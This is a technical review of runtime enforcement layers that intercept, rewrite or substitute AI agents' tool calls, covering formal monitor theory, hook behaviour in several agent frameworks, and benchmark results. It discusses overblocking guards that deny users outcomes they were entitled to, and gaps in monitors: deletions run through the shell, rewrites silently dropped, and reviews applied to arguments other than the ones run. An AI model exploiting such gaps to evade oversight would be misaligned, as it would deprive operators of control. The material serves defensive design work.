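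Bielova and Massacci also show that the automaton from the proof always outputs the longest opening part of the input that obeys the policy, so it never runs an action that the program didn't request. Given `read(a)`, `delete(a)`, `write(b)` and a ban on deletion, it would run only `read(a)`, because every longer opening part includes the deletion. The proof that edit automata can enforce such a wide range of policies therefore relies on delaying and withholding actions, and it isn't evidence that a quarantine is a good response to a deletion request.

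Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti describe a hospital's drug-dispensing system in which the standard automata would stop all requests by all doctors for all drugs if one doctor forgot to enter a research protocol number. Their alternative defines good behaviour in terms of repeated iterations, which here could be single dispensations, so one faulty iteration doesn't have to block the rest. Treating each tool call as a separate unit has a similar effect for agents, because the layer replaces the deletion and `write(b)` runs as usual, but it doesn't help the operator choose the replacement.

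Other proposals limit the correction itself. Predictability, modelled on continuity in calculus, requires roughly that a small departure from acceptable input cause only a small departure in the output. Taleb et al. (2023) mention research that would tie the correction to the original by a chosen relation, which can be an equivalence or an ordering of better and worse sequences. Designers of shields, which correct the output of a control system, aim for the smallest change that works.

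All of these conditions need a measure of closeness or quality, and a good one is hard to find for tool calls. Counting changed actions doesn't work, because replacing `delete(a)` with `quarantine(a)` is one change, and so is replacing it with the `write(b)` that blanks another file. An ordering based on effects would work better. For instance, the operator could require any replacement for a deletion to remove the folder from its old location, leave all other files alone, and keep the contents recoverable for 30 days. These requirements would allow a working quarantine but rule out the `write(b)`. But someone has to write such requirements for each kind of risky call, which means deciding in advance what people usually want from it.

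### Monitors that must return a result

Edit automata also don't model the results of actions. The program sends actions, and the monitor can keep collecting them indefinitely. In the file-lock example, an agent that requested `read(f)` would need the file's contents before it could produce the `write(f)` call. The automaton would run the read only after the unlock, so the two would wait for each other forever. The model can't represent even a two-line program that reads an input and prints it.

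*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) proposed a model that fits agents better, the mandatory results automaton. *Modeling runtime enforcement with mandatory results automata* (Dolzhenko, Ligatti and Reddy, 2015) is a later journal article on the same model. The automaton can change both actions and their results, and it must return a result for each action before the program can request another. For example, if it runs `quarantine(a)` in place of `delete(a)`, it gets the drive's result and can then return that result or a different one to the agent. It can also run further actions before returning a result, or deny a call by returning a result without running anything.

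Because the monitor must answer the program, it has less freedom to delay actions. In the file-lock example, it can hold back `lock(f)` only if it gives the program an answer anyway. If it returns "locked" without running the lock, it is feigning the action. That may work for a lock, but the monitor can't feign `read(f)` because it doesn't have the file's contents.

Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, found that result-returning monitors can still enforce a strictly larger class of policies than the safety policies, including some nontrivial liveness policies, which require something good to happen eventually. Suppose a policy requires a notice to the folder's owner after every quarantine. A halting monitor can't make the agent send the notice, but a monitor that runs its own actions can send it before returning the result to the agent, provided the mail service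 responds.

Suppose the monitor quarantines the folder but returns "folder deleted". If the policy covers only actions, the monitor is sound, because no deletion ran. Transparency doesn't apply, because the request broke the policy. A monitor can therefore meet both conditions while giving the agent false information. A policy that also covers results could prevent this, for example by requiring the result of a replaced call to name the action that ran, but the operator has to think of including such a rule.

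The result of a tool call also affects what the agent requests next. The theory of edit automata compares a requested sequence with an executed one and assumes that the monitor's actions don't change the requests. But an agent that receives "folder deleted" may create a new folder at the same path, while one that receives "moved to quarantine" may ask the user what to do. After the first substitution, nobody can observe what the agent would have requested without it. An operator can still prove that every executed call obeys the policy, but not that the task ended as it would have if the original call had run.

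### Where agents depart from the assumptions

These guarantees hold only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the program can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that a policy on sending has to cover them all. Similarly, an agent could get around a rule on `delete_folder` by deleting the folder from the command line.

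Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can't stop time from passing, for example, so it can't enforce a limit in seconds by halting the agent. The folder example has a similar problem, because the storage system erases the quarantined folder after 30 days without any further tool call. If a lawsuit begins on day 20 and the documents must survive, stopping the agent won't prevent the erasure. The operator needs control over the storage system's own erasure, or a replacement tool that never erases anything automatically.

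The formal models also treat each action as a symbol with a fixed meaning. If the policy accepts `quarantine(a)`, a monitor that runs it is sound, whatever then happens on the drive. With real tools, the effect depends on the arguments, the permissions and the state of the server, as the quarantine with a retention of 0 days showed. At the extreme, a tool may run any script the agent supplies. Its name then gives almost no information about its effect, and no algorithm can determine for every possible script whether running it will delete a file. An operator can restrict such a tool to a short list of known commands or run it without access to the shared drive. Either restriction makes the tool more predictable but less useful.

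The remaining assumption is that each run, taken alone, either obeys the policy or doesn't. A monitor can't enforce a policy that fails this test. Schneider's example is a limit on information flow, meaning what someone can infer from the program's behaviour. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file and then emails a summary of the department's work. Whether the summary leaks anything about salaries depends partly on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, which can't be determined from the actual run alone. A monitor could instead enforce a stricter policy, such as no outside email after reading the file, but this would also block harmless messages.

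The user's purpose is usually missing from the sequence as well, so a monitor that receives only tool calls can't consider it. A layer that also reads the conversation could, but its policy would have to classify ordinary language. If the operator uses a language model for this, it may classify the same conversation differently each time, whereas the theorems assume a fixed test of whether a sequence is acceptable. The layer can still guarantee that no `delete_folder` call runs, because that rule depends only on the tool's name.

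## What agent frameworks let operators replace, and what they record

Most operators build their enforcement layer on an existing agent framework or gateway, and these differ in what they let the operator's code change in a tool call. Strands Agents' documentation describes replacing one tool with another. Claude Code, OpenClaw and Redpanda's gateway let the operator change a call's arguments but not which tool is called.

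### Changing the tool or only its arguments

In Strands Agents, a hook that runs before a tool call receives an object describing the call. In the TypeScript version, the object's `toolUse` field holds the tool name, the arguments and the identifier. Another field, `selectedTool`, is empty until a hook puts a replacement tool in it. In the published example, a hook substitutes a safer tool by changing both the name and `selectedTool`, but the Strands Agents reference also covers hooks that change only one.

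| What the hook changes | Tool that runs | Name left on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Only `selectedTool` | `quarantine_folder` | `delete_folder` |
| Only the name | `quarantine_folder`, if the framework finds a tool with that name | `quarantine_folder` |
| Both | `quarantine_folder` | `quarantine_folder` |

If a hook sets only `selectedTool`, the agent isn't told about the substitution unless the result mentions the quarantine. If a hook changes only the tool's name, the framework looks up the new name in its registry, the list of tools it holds for the agent. The replacement then has to be on that list, so the agent can probably call it directly too. Setting `selectedTool` supplies the tool itself, so the operator may be able to keep it off the list. This would help if `quarantine_folder` runs under an administrative account and should be reachable only through the substitution rule.

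Developers should test the Python version of the example before copying it. It reads the tool's name as an attribute, `event.tool_use.name`, but a few lines later sets it as a dictionary entry, `event.tool_use["name"]`. Most of the guide's other Python examples treat `tool_use` as a dictionary, and reading `.name` from an ordinary Python dictionary raises an error.

Strands Agents also has a newer feature called interventions, in which the operator's code returns a typed action such as "deny" or "transform" instead of editing the call directly. Kamino notes that a typed action shows the framework the intent behind a change, while an edited field shows only that something changed. The function behind a "transform" receives the same object that a hook does, so it could presumably replace the tool as well, but Kamino only tried changing arguments with it.

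A Claude Code hook can return new arguments in a field called `updatedInput`. *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, Anthropic's guide to the same hooks in its library for building agents, describes fields for the decision, the reason and the new arguments, but none for another tool. This limit matters less for shell commands, because the whole command is an argument. For example, a hook can change `rm -r /srv/reports/2024` into an `mv` command that moves the folder to quarantine. This is technically argument rewriting, since the tool is `Bash` both times, but it has the same effect as substituting a tool. A log that lists only tool names would not show the change.

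Tool calls can also be rewritten for reasons other than safety. Claude Code has a tool that lets Claude ask the user a question, and Anthropic documents a hook that collects the answer through the application's own interface and adds it to the tool's arguments. A reviewer who saw only the executed call might conclude that Claude had answered its own question.

Hooks in OpenClaw can return new parameters for a tool call, block it or request approval, but they can't switch the call to a different tool. A separate hook lets plugins add environment variables to shell commands. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they can change what a command does even though its text stays the same. OpenClaw therefore discards dangerous ones, including any that change where the system looks for programs.

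The draft Agent Policy Specification likewise limits its "transform" and "redact" decisions to arguments. The Agent Governance Toolkit is a separate product from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. Its version for .NET, a Microsoft development platform, evaluates a call and returns a decision with cleaned arguments. In Microsoft's example, the application writes the tool's name into the call that runs. A developer could write a different name there, but then the application would be making the substitution, and the toolkit would have evaluated a different tool from the one that runs.

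Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a plug-in for using the same toolkit in Strands. The plug-in can allow a tool call, deny it, or "steer" the agent by cancelling the call and returning advice.

Two gateways handle calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools. MuleSoft's *MCP Tool Mapping Policy* changes the tool names that agents see. For example, an agent may call `weather_lookup`, which the gateway translates back to `get_weather` before the server receives the call. The same tool runs either way, so this is not substitution either. Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* describes a preview feature that can mask or remove fields in requests and results, and reject calls whose arguments fall outside set limits.

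### When two hooks disagree

When several hooks select a tool, Strands Agents uses the last selection, but this rule doesn't cover conflicts where one hook selects a tool and another only changes the name. Suppose one hook selects the quarantine tool and renames the call to match, and a later hook renames the call to `archive_folder`. According to the Strands Agents reference, the framework looks up a tool by its new name only if `selectedTool` is empty, so the quarantine tool would run under the name `archive_folder`, which matches neither the tool the agent requested nor the one that ran.

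In Strands Agents, operators can number hooks to control the order in which they run. Lower numbers run first, and the default is 0. The framework's own earliest and latest hooks run at −100 and 100, but operators can use any value, including plus and minus infinity. An operator can therefore copy the request before any other hook changes it and check the final call after all other hooks have run.

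Hooks that only count calls depend on this order too. A recipe in the same guide limits how often the agent may use a tool, counting calls by tool name. If the counter runs before the substitution, it counts each replaced deletion as a call to `delete_folder`, so a limit on `quarantine_folder` doesn't apply to those calls.

Claude Code runs all matching hooks at the same time, and they can finish in any order. Anthropic ranks their decisions, so "deny" beats "defer", "defer" beats "ask", and "ask" beats "allow". A deferred call waits until the application resumes it. This ranking determines whether a call runs, but if two hooks supply different new arguments, it is unknown which set will be used. Anthropic advises developers to write hooks that don't rely on one another. It is probably safest to put all changes to a given tool's arguments in one hook.

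OpenClaw uses the last set of parameters that a hook returns, unless a hook has already requested approval, but each hook starts from the original request. Suppose the agent requests a `retention_days` of 0, one hook changes it to 30, and a later hook corrects the spelling of the path. If the later hook returns a complete set of parameters, that set still contains the 0, which replaces the safer value of 30. Testing each hook alone would not reveal this problem.

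Microsoft's toolkit lets the operator choose what wins when policies conflict: any denial, any permission, the highest priority, or the most specific scope. If any permission wins, a broad rule allowing file tools would override a ban on `delete_folder`. The toolkit's plug-in for Strands Agents instead uses a fixed order, checking denials first, then guidance, then permissions. It denies any call that matches no rule.

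Redpanda combines policies so that adding one can only narrow what a caller sees. This works for limits and masks because one can be stricter than another. For example, a maximum of 10 results is stricter than a maximum of 20. Replacement tools often can't be ranked this way. Quarantine keeps the folder for 30 days, while an archive might keep it for years but open it to more people. A system can't choose the stricter one unless the operator has decided what counts as stricter for that folder.

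### Whether people approve the call that runs

In Claude Code, the rewrite normally happens before the user approves the call. According to Anthropic, a hook can return new arguments with "allow", which approves them automatically, or with "ask", which shows them to the user. The "ask" prompt also has a label identifying the settings, plugin or skill (a reusable set of instructions) that the hook came from. If the hook returns no decision, the changed call goes through the ordinary permission check.

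A user who answers such a prompt approves the call that will run, but it is unknown whether the prompt also shows what Claude originally requested. If it shows only the `mv` command, a user who wanted the folder gone may approve it without realising that it replaces a deletion. With "allow", the same code rewrites the call and approves it, so no person has a chance to catch a mistake before the call runs.

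In auto mode, a classifier decides on calls that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic explains that the server reviews the arguments Claude wrote, but the hook may return different ones, so the call that runs could differ from the one reviewed. If the hook changes the arguments without returning a decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call. Claude can then request the changed call itself so that the server can review it. If Claude repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next response, the hook still runs and can deny the call or send it to the permission prompt, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so the call that runs is the one the server reviewed.

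This procedure replaces argument rewriting with advice to Claude. Claude's second request is for the safer command, so the requested and executed calls match, but this requires another exchange with the model. The procedure also prevents a loop in which the server reviews one version of the command and the hook keeps producing another.

The rule has wide exceptions. In terminal and VS Code sessions connected directly to Anthropic's interface, command hooks from settings or a plugin's hooks file can change calls to the shell and file-editing tools without triggering this denial. The denial can still appear if a hook changed an earlier call in the same response, or if a `Bash` command includes a request to run outside the sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. It is unknown whether the classifier reviews the changed arguments in the exempt cases, so an operator who relies on auto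 mode to check rewritten shell commands should test this.

OpenClaw's freeze on approved parameters doesn't extend to parameters that have only passed its earlier checks. Its trusted policies, which cover matters such as budgets and workspace rules, run before ordinary hooks, so a hook could change a call after a trusted policy has passed it. OpenClaw's sandbox and its approvals for shell commands still apply, but an operator shouldn't assume that a trusted policy has checked the final arguments.

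In Strands Agents, the effect of substituting a tool call depends on whether the operator's code does it before or after asking a person for approval. In Kamino's approval trial, the code asked the person to approve deleting `old_report.pdf` if the tool's name was `delete_file`. With a substitution after the approval, the person would have approved a deletion that never happened. If the substitution ran first and renamed the call, the name check would not match and the person would not be asked. An approval step that runs after the substitution has to check for the replacement's name and mention the original request in its text.

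Pausing for approval may also cause a rewrite to run twice. In Strands Agents, a hook pauses the agent by calling `interrupt`. When the agent resumes, `interrupt` returns the person's answer immediately. This suggests that the hook restarts from the beginning, and rewriting hooks ahead of it may run again too. Running them twice is harmless if the rewrites are idempotent, but a rewrite that adds a prefix to a path would add it twice and send the folder to the wrong place.

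Gateways can change a tool call in ways the application can't detect. Microsoft notes that the MCP specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before the call goes to the server. But a gateway such as Redpanda's changes requests after they leave the application, so the server may receive different inputs from the ones the user checked.

### Rewrites that have no effect

A framework may run a hook but ignore the safer call it returns. In Claude Code, the `Monitor` tool can also start shell commands. A hook that covers only `Bash` still runs for these commands, and it receives what looks like an ordinary `Bash` call. The hook can deny the command or have Claude Code ask the user, but any new arguments it returns have no effect. If it rewrites an `rm` command, the original `rm` still goes on to the ordinary permission check. To rewrite these commands, the operator has to include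 `Monitor` in the hook's pattern. This behaviour requires version 2.1.314 or later.

Claude Code also drops new arguments that a hook returns with "defer" or puts in the wrong part of its output. Hooks that run in the background can't change a call because the agent continues without waiting for them. When an ordinary command hook reaches its time limit, Claude Code fails open by default, so the rewrite is lost and the original call continues to the permission check. The agent library has a safer default, because a hook written as a callback function blocks the call when it times out.

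Anthropic recommends the permission system over a hook's own condition filter for hard prohibitions. An operator could combine a permission rule with the rewriting hook here. Since changed arguments go through permission checks, a rule forbidding `rm` should let the rewritten `mv` pass and stop any `rm` the hook failed to rewrite. An operator should test the combination with both `Bash` and `Monitor` before relying on it.

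OpenClaw can block or observe calls to the tools of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it can't rewrite their parameters. A rule that replaces a risky command with a safer one therefore needs a separate version for Codex that blocks the command instead.

Microsoft's toolkit returns cleaned arguments, but the application has to use them. Microsoft's example does this. If an application passes on the original arguments instead, they go through uncleaned even though the toolkit approved the call.

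Redpanda shows a badge on gateways that save data policies but don't enforce them. Its masks and removals can also miss a field whose location has changed. A strict rule then denies the call, while a rule that permits missing fields lets the data through. By default, rules that operators create in the visual form permit missing fields, and rules they write as text are strict. So two operators who think they have set up the same protection may get opposite results when a supplier renames a field.

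These cases can also make logs inaccurate. A hook that logs its own rewrites would record a change to the `Monitor` command even though the original ran. To show which call actually ran, the log needs data captured after the rewriting stage, preferably from the tool itself.

### What the agent and the user learn

In Strands Agents, an agent can infer the substitution from the renamed call, but it gets no explanation. In Claude Code, the agent may be able to infer it from the result. In an example from Anthropic, a hook redirects all of Claude's file writes to a sandbox folder. The result of the `Write` tool includes the new path, so Claude can notice that it differs from the one it requested.

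Claude Code sends text in `additionalContext` to Claude and text in `systemMessage` only to the user, so an operator who wants to tell both about a rewrite has to use both fields. Some events discard `systemMessage` or send it elsewhere, so Anthropic advises applications that need reliable access to hook decisions to log them separately.

Anthropic warns that if a hook strips error details Claude needs from a result, Claude may continue on a false assumption. Claude Code itself also misled Claude before version 2.1.210. When a callback hook timed out before a tool call, the call did not run, but Claude received a message that the user had rejected it. Anthropic reports that this made unattended sessions stop and wait for input. Later versions correctly give the timeout as the reason.

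Redpanda's gateway adds argument limits to the tool description, so agents receive them before making a request. If the operator requires a retention of at least one day, the description includes this minimum. The agent is then less likely to request 0, which leaves fewer calls to correct. The gateway still rejects any call that breaks a limit and identifies the argument at fault.

If an operator uses name mapping carelessly, it can hide what a tool does from the agent. MuleSoft intends the feature to make tools easier for models to understand, and also lets operators rewrite descriptions. But an operator could present a quarantine tool as `delete_folder`. The agent would request exactly the tool the gateway offered, so no call would change, yet the agent would wrongly treat the folder as deleted.

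### What remains of the requested call

The main open question about Strands Agents is whether the stored conversation keeps the original tool name after a hook renames a call. Renaming overwrites the original if the hook edits the same object that the conversation stores, but the conversation may keep the original if the hook edits a copy. A comment in the published example says the renaming lets the model see the substitution, which suggests that the new name reaches the model's context.

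Strands Agents' *strands.telemetry.tracer* sends a step-by-step technical record of the run, called a trace, through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for such records. It is also unknown whether the trace includes the requested tool name, the executed name or both. An operator can find out by running one harmless substitution and inspecting the stored messages and the trace.

When the TypeScript version of Strands Agents converts the event that describes a pending call to text, it includes only the event's type and its `toolUse` field, leaving out `selectedTool`. A log that saves this text after a hook substitutes the quarantine tool therefore has only one of the two tool names. It shows `delete_folder` if the hook selected the quarantine tool without renaming the call, or `quarantine_folder` if the hook renamed it.

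More information is available while the program is running. In the TypeScript version of Strands Agents, a read-only field on the event holds the tool that the framework first found, so a later hook can read the original tool's name but not the original arguments. In the Python version, the event after a call gives hooks the tool that ran and the parameters it received. Strands Agents treats the identifier issued by the model as authoritative even if a hook changes the name or arguments, so an early hook can save the request under that identifier, and a hook after the call can add what ran.

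Strands Agents advises developers to log changes "for debugging and audit purposes". In its example, a hook logs a calculator's result before reformatting it, so the record contains both versions. The example that replaces a sensitive tool has no logging, so a developer who copies it has to add that separately.

What gets recorded also depends on where the developer puts the logger. Kamino registered a guard that denied deletions, followed by an audit logger. The logger recorded the request to list files but neither of the two requests to delete them, because a denial skips the remaining steps. Placing the logger first would capture the deletion requests, but it would run before the system had decided what to do with them. To record the decision as well, an operator needs to log at both points or have the guard write its own entry.

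Claude Code passes the original arguments to one hook before a tool call. After the call succeeds, it passes the arguments the tool received to another hook, and Anthropic provides an identifier to match the two. Calls that start but fail go to a different hook, so a logger has to cover both success and failure. Anthropic says telemetry still captures the original result when a hook replaces it. It is unknown which version of the arguments telemetry keeps when a hook rewrites them.

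OpenClaw plugins can use hooks to replace a tool result before it enters the stored transcript, or to keep a message out of the transcript entirely. Blocking the write does not block the tool, so a folder could be in quarantine while the transcript lacks the message that reports it. Operators may have good reasons to keep secrets out of a transcript, but that transcript is then unreliable as the only evidence of what ran. OpenClaw's approval and audit information includes the filtered values of added environment variables.

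Redpanda describes its audit record in more detail than the other gateways do. According to Redpanda, the log marks a call as "Denied" or "Masked" and lists the result of each policy that matched, so a reviewer can tell that a policy changed the data and which one did. It is unknown whether the log keeps the original values, and keeping them could defeat the purpose of masking a secret. Redpanda's preview page compares requests before and after the rules run, which helps an operator check a policy in advance but does not record a real call.

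Microsoft's toolkit produces an event for each evaluation. In Microsoft's example, the log entry lists the tool, the agent and whether the toolkit allowed the call, but not the arguments. MuleSoft can log each name translation, an option it describes as a debugging aid. Without that log, a reviewer could mistake a change of name for a change of tool, because the agent's record shows `weather_lookup` and the server's shows `get_weather`.

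### Comparison as of October 2026

Documentation describes intended behaviour, usually for a particular version. It can show that a framework has a field for a replacement tool, but not how many operators use it or whether the replacements prevent harm. It may also contain errors, as the mixed notation in the Python example suggests. Kamino's trials give some outside confirmation that interventions in Strands Agents work as described, but they used one small model and version 1.46.0, and none of them replaced a tool.

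LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Gemini CLI, and OpenAI's Agents SDK are other tools for building or running agents. All the answers for them are marked unknown, so they may or may not support tool substitution.

| System | What the operator can change | Which change wins | Approval before or after the change | Whether the agent is told | Whether the requested call is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
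| Strands Agents hooks | Tool, name and arguments | Last hook to select a tool | Depends on the order of the operator's code | If the hook renames the call or the result reports the change | Unknown for stored messages and trace; hooks can copy it |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Arguments | Strictest decision; winning arguments unknown | User approval after; auto-mode review can come before | If the result reveals it or the operator adds a note | Available to hooks; stored record unknown |
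| OpenClaw | Arguments | Last set returned, until a hook requests approval | After; later hooks cannot change the approved arguments | Unknown | Available to hooks; stored record unknown |
| Agent Policy Specification, draft | Arguments | Unknown | No approval decision listed | Told of denials; rewrites unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft's toolkit for .NET | Arguments | Operator chooses how allow and deny rules combine; winning arguments unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
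| Same toolkit in Strands Agents | Nothing; it allows, denies or advises | Denial, then advice, then permission | No change to approve | Receives the reason or advice | Unknown |
| MuleSoft | Displayed tool name and description | Unknown | Unknown | Receives only the new name | Optional log of both names; arguments unknown |
| Redpanda, preview | Arguments and results | Strictest policy | Unknown | Receives argument limits in advance; masking unknown | Log marks the change; original values unknown |
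| LangChain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google ADK | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini CLI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

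## What controlled tests have measured

Experiments are needed to find out how often an agent still finishes its task under an enforcement layer, and whether the user gets a true account afterwards, because a proof about the layer can't show either. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025. Most test layers that stop a call, refer it to a person or send the agent advice, and very few test a layer that runs a different action instead.

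### AgentSpec and its option to run another action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for writing enforcement rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions that must all be true, and what the layer then does. For the folder example, a rule might look roughly like this:

```
rule @protect_shared_folder
trigger delete_folder
check
    is_shared_path
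enforce
    invoke_action(quarantine_folder, retention_days = 30)
end
```

The language has four enforcement options. `stop` ends the agent's task, and `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead. `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it is about to break and has it plan a corrective action. `invoke_action` runs an action the operator chose in advance, so it is the closest of the four to tool substitution. The formal definition of `invoke_action` adds the operator's action to the run but, unlike that of `stop`, does not remove the pending step, so it is unclear whether the agent's own action is dropped or also runs.

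The tests cover code execution, household robots and driving. For code, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The headline claim of over 90% probably excludes two categories in which the agent's programs didn't contain the risk in question, since the rate without them is 91%. The researchers then acted as the user and inspected the flagged programs. They let 58 run because they judged them harmless and refused the other 275, so a person decided whether each flagged program ran.

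The robot tests used ten kinds of hazard, such as fire, electric shock and breakage. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the unsafe instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules. The published example rule stops a robot that is about to pour water onto a laptop, but it doesn't substitute a safer action, such as putting the mug down or watering a plant.

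Only the driving tests come close to testing replacement. They used eight scenarios in which driving software had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. With the rules in place, the software complied every time. One rule, for example, sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking when a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. This resembles rewriting a tool call's arguments to fixed values, because the same software keeps driving with safer settings. However, driving software replans constantly, so a poor setting may matter only for a moment, whereas a folder deletion happens once.

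Wang and colleagues don't break their results down by enforcement option, so none of the published figures can be attributed specifically to `invoke_action` replacing one tool call with another.

A side experiment shows why compliance is a weak measure of how good a replacement action is. A language model wrote its own driving rules, which prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Its collision rule stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the researchers' rule let the car slow, follow or overtake smoothly. Both rules passed the collision test and count as sound in enforcement theory, but most passengers would clearly prefer the smoother ride.

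### Choosing among interventions

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, tested whether a layer can choose the right response to a risky plan. The layer receives the agent's planned tool calls before any run. Nine fixed rules check things such as permissions, irreversible actions and budgets, and a separate check scans the arguments for passwords and sensitive paths. A simple statistical model also gives the whole plan a risk score between 0 and 1. The layer then takes the first response on this list that applies.

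| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation, risk score of at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical violation, lower risk score | Ask the user |
| A high-severity violation | Ask the user |
| A medium-severity violation | Send the plan back for revision |
| None of these, but a risk score of at least 0.70 | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Allow |

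On 128 artificial test cases, the full system chose the labelled response 64.1% of the time. The figure was 36.7% for the rules alone and 19.5% for the risk score alone. The gain of 27.3 percentage points over the rules came from 35 cases in which the risk score changed "ask the user" to "block", which was the labelled response. Adding the score did not make the system better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, since the rules alone gave the same safe-or-unsafe result in every case.

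The benchmark has 428 cases, but the stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491, so some test cases may also have been used for training.

Hossain and colleagues wrote a harder set of 200 cases without using the vocabulary of their rules, and the system's accuracy fell to 43.5%. The system never asked for a revision. Of the 40 cases labelled for revision, it sent 25 to the user and allowed 15. GPT-4o, a general language model acting as a judge, reached 55.5% on the same set but took about 1,200 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.2 for the system.

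Replacement was not among the choices, and adding it would make the problem harder, because the layer would have to pick a suitable tool as well as recognise that one is needed. The researchers also scored each choice against a label and did not let the agent continue afterwards. Their figures therefore measure agreement with the people who wrote the labels, not whether an intervention helped anyone finish a task. The guards in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) have even fewer choices: pass, block, or give corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

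### What a refusal costs

The case for substitution depends partly on the downsides of refusing a call. Sigdel and Baral measured those downsides in 225 replays of recorded tool calls. The replays combined five groups of tasks, five levels of strictness, three levels of simulated tool failure and three random seeds, with 45 runs at each level of strictness.

| Level of strictness | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed | Calls run per call needed |
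|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.77 |
| Schema checks | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.34 |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.34 |
| Limits on arguments, budgets and retries | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 1.69 |
| Approvals and removal of secrets | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.38 |

The fall from 35.6% to 6.7% probably overstates how much a working agent would lose. When the layer blocks a call, it returns a hint, such as using a path inside the workspace. A working agent could follow the hint and try again, but in a recording the next call is already fixed. Sigdel and Baral judge the hints only by indirect measures and say that stronger claims would need a study with people.

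The layer can also transform a call instead of blocking it, but the results include no separate figure for transformed calls. The main safety measure counts only unsafe calls that the layer blocked, so a deletion that the layer turned into a working quarantine would not count as prevented.

Tests with live agents show much smaller drops in task completion. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that denies calls forbidden by a formal policy, and reports results on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Without the guard, agents ran at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, none of which ran. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when each denial came with feedback, and 68.9% when it did not. Only the drop without feedback was statistically significant. The effect varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of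 6.5, so the average may not apply to a particular agent.

Recovery depends heavily on how accurately the guard selects which calls to block. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), one guard blocked calls in 2.6% of harmless episodes, and 91.7% of the episodes it interrupted still ended in the safe state the test specified. Another guard blocked calls in 24.7% of harmless episodes, and 64.6% of the episodes it interrupted ended in the specified state. In 101 harmless episodes, this second guard never approved a call that the user was entitled to, and 100 of those episodes failed.

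Agents also seem good at repairing a call once they know what is wrong with it. *StateMirror* (2026) reports that coding agents fixed 95 of 100 faulty tool calls after receiving feedback before the calls ran. These were mistakes, such as errors a coding agent might make about the files it is working on, and an agent has no reason to keep them. It may be less willing to give up a deletion the user asked for. But in *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents revised their plans 31 times after safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe call. Task completion stayed between 70% and 71% with or without the guard. When the system itself rewrote an agent's text answers, usefulness fell by 22.3%. Because that result is for text rather than tool calls, it is only weak evidence about rewriting arguments.

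These results weaken the argument that a denial leaves the task undone, since agents often found an acceptable way forward afterwards.

A good outcome right after an intervention can also be misleading. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracks agents from the block to the end of the task. In 12 of 13 runs in which a guard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to complete an acceptable one. In nine other runs, the guard blocked an action that was in effect authorised, and the agent never recovered the outcome the user was entitled to. A block by the tested guard could also affect whether the next sensitive call received its usual check. Tests of substitution should therefore also run to the end of the task.

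### Replacement in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested replacement directly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) placed a component called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield can either offer the learner only safe actions or let it choose freely and replace any choice that would break a safety rule. The second arrangement has the same structure as tool substitution.

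Krasowski and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three methods of keeping a learner safe:

- **Action replacement** swaps an unsafe action for a safe one.
- **Projection** moves an unsafe action to the closest safe one.
- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses.

Replacement performed best in the experiments, which involved balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor drone. This result is encouraging but doesn't transfer easily to tool calls. The purpose of a motor command is built into the reward, so a replacement that keeps the drone level is plainly a good one. There is no similar reward for judging whether quarantining a folder instead of deleting it serves a user who wanted to free disk space. Projection is even harder to transfer, because it needs a way to measure how close two tool calls are. Masking has a simple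 counterpart, which is to leave `delete_folder` off the agent's list of tools.

Replacement also requires a choice about what the learner should learn from when it proposes an unsafe action, the shield runs a safe one instead, and the environment returns a reward.

| What goes into training | Likely effect on the learner |
|---|---|
| The proposed action, with the reward | It credits the unsafe action with the safe action's result and may keep proposing it |
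| The proposed action, with a penalty | It learns to avoid the unsafe action |
| The executed action, with the reward | It learns what the safe action does, but nothing about the unsafe one |
| Both, with a penalty on the proposed action | It learns to prefer the safe action to the unsafe one |

Alshiekh and colleagues accept the first option as long as the shield stays in place permanently. The shield always corrects the unsafe action, so the learner never has to stop choosing it, and removing the shield later would therefore be dangerous. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, adding a penalty whenever the safety check was triggered improved training.

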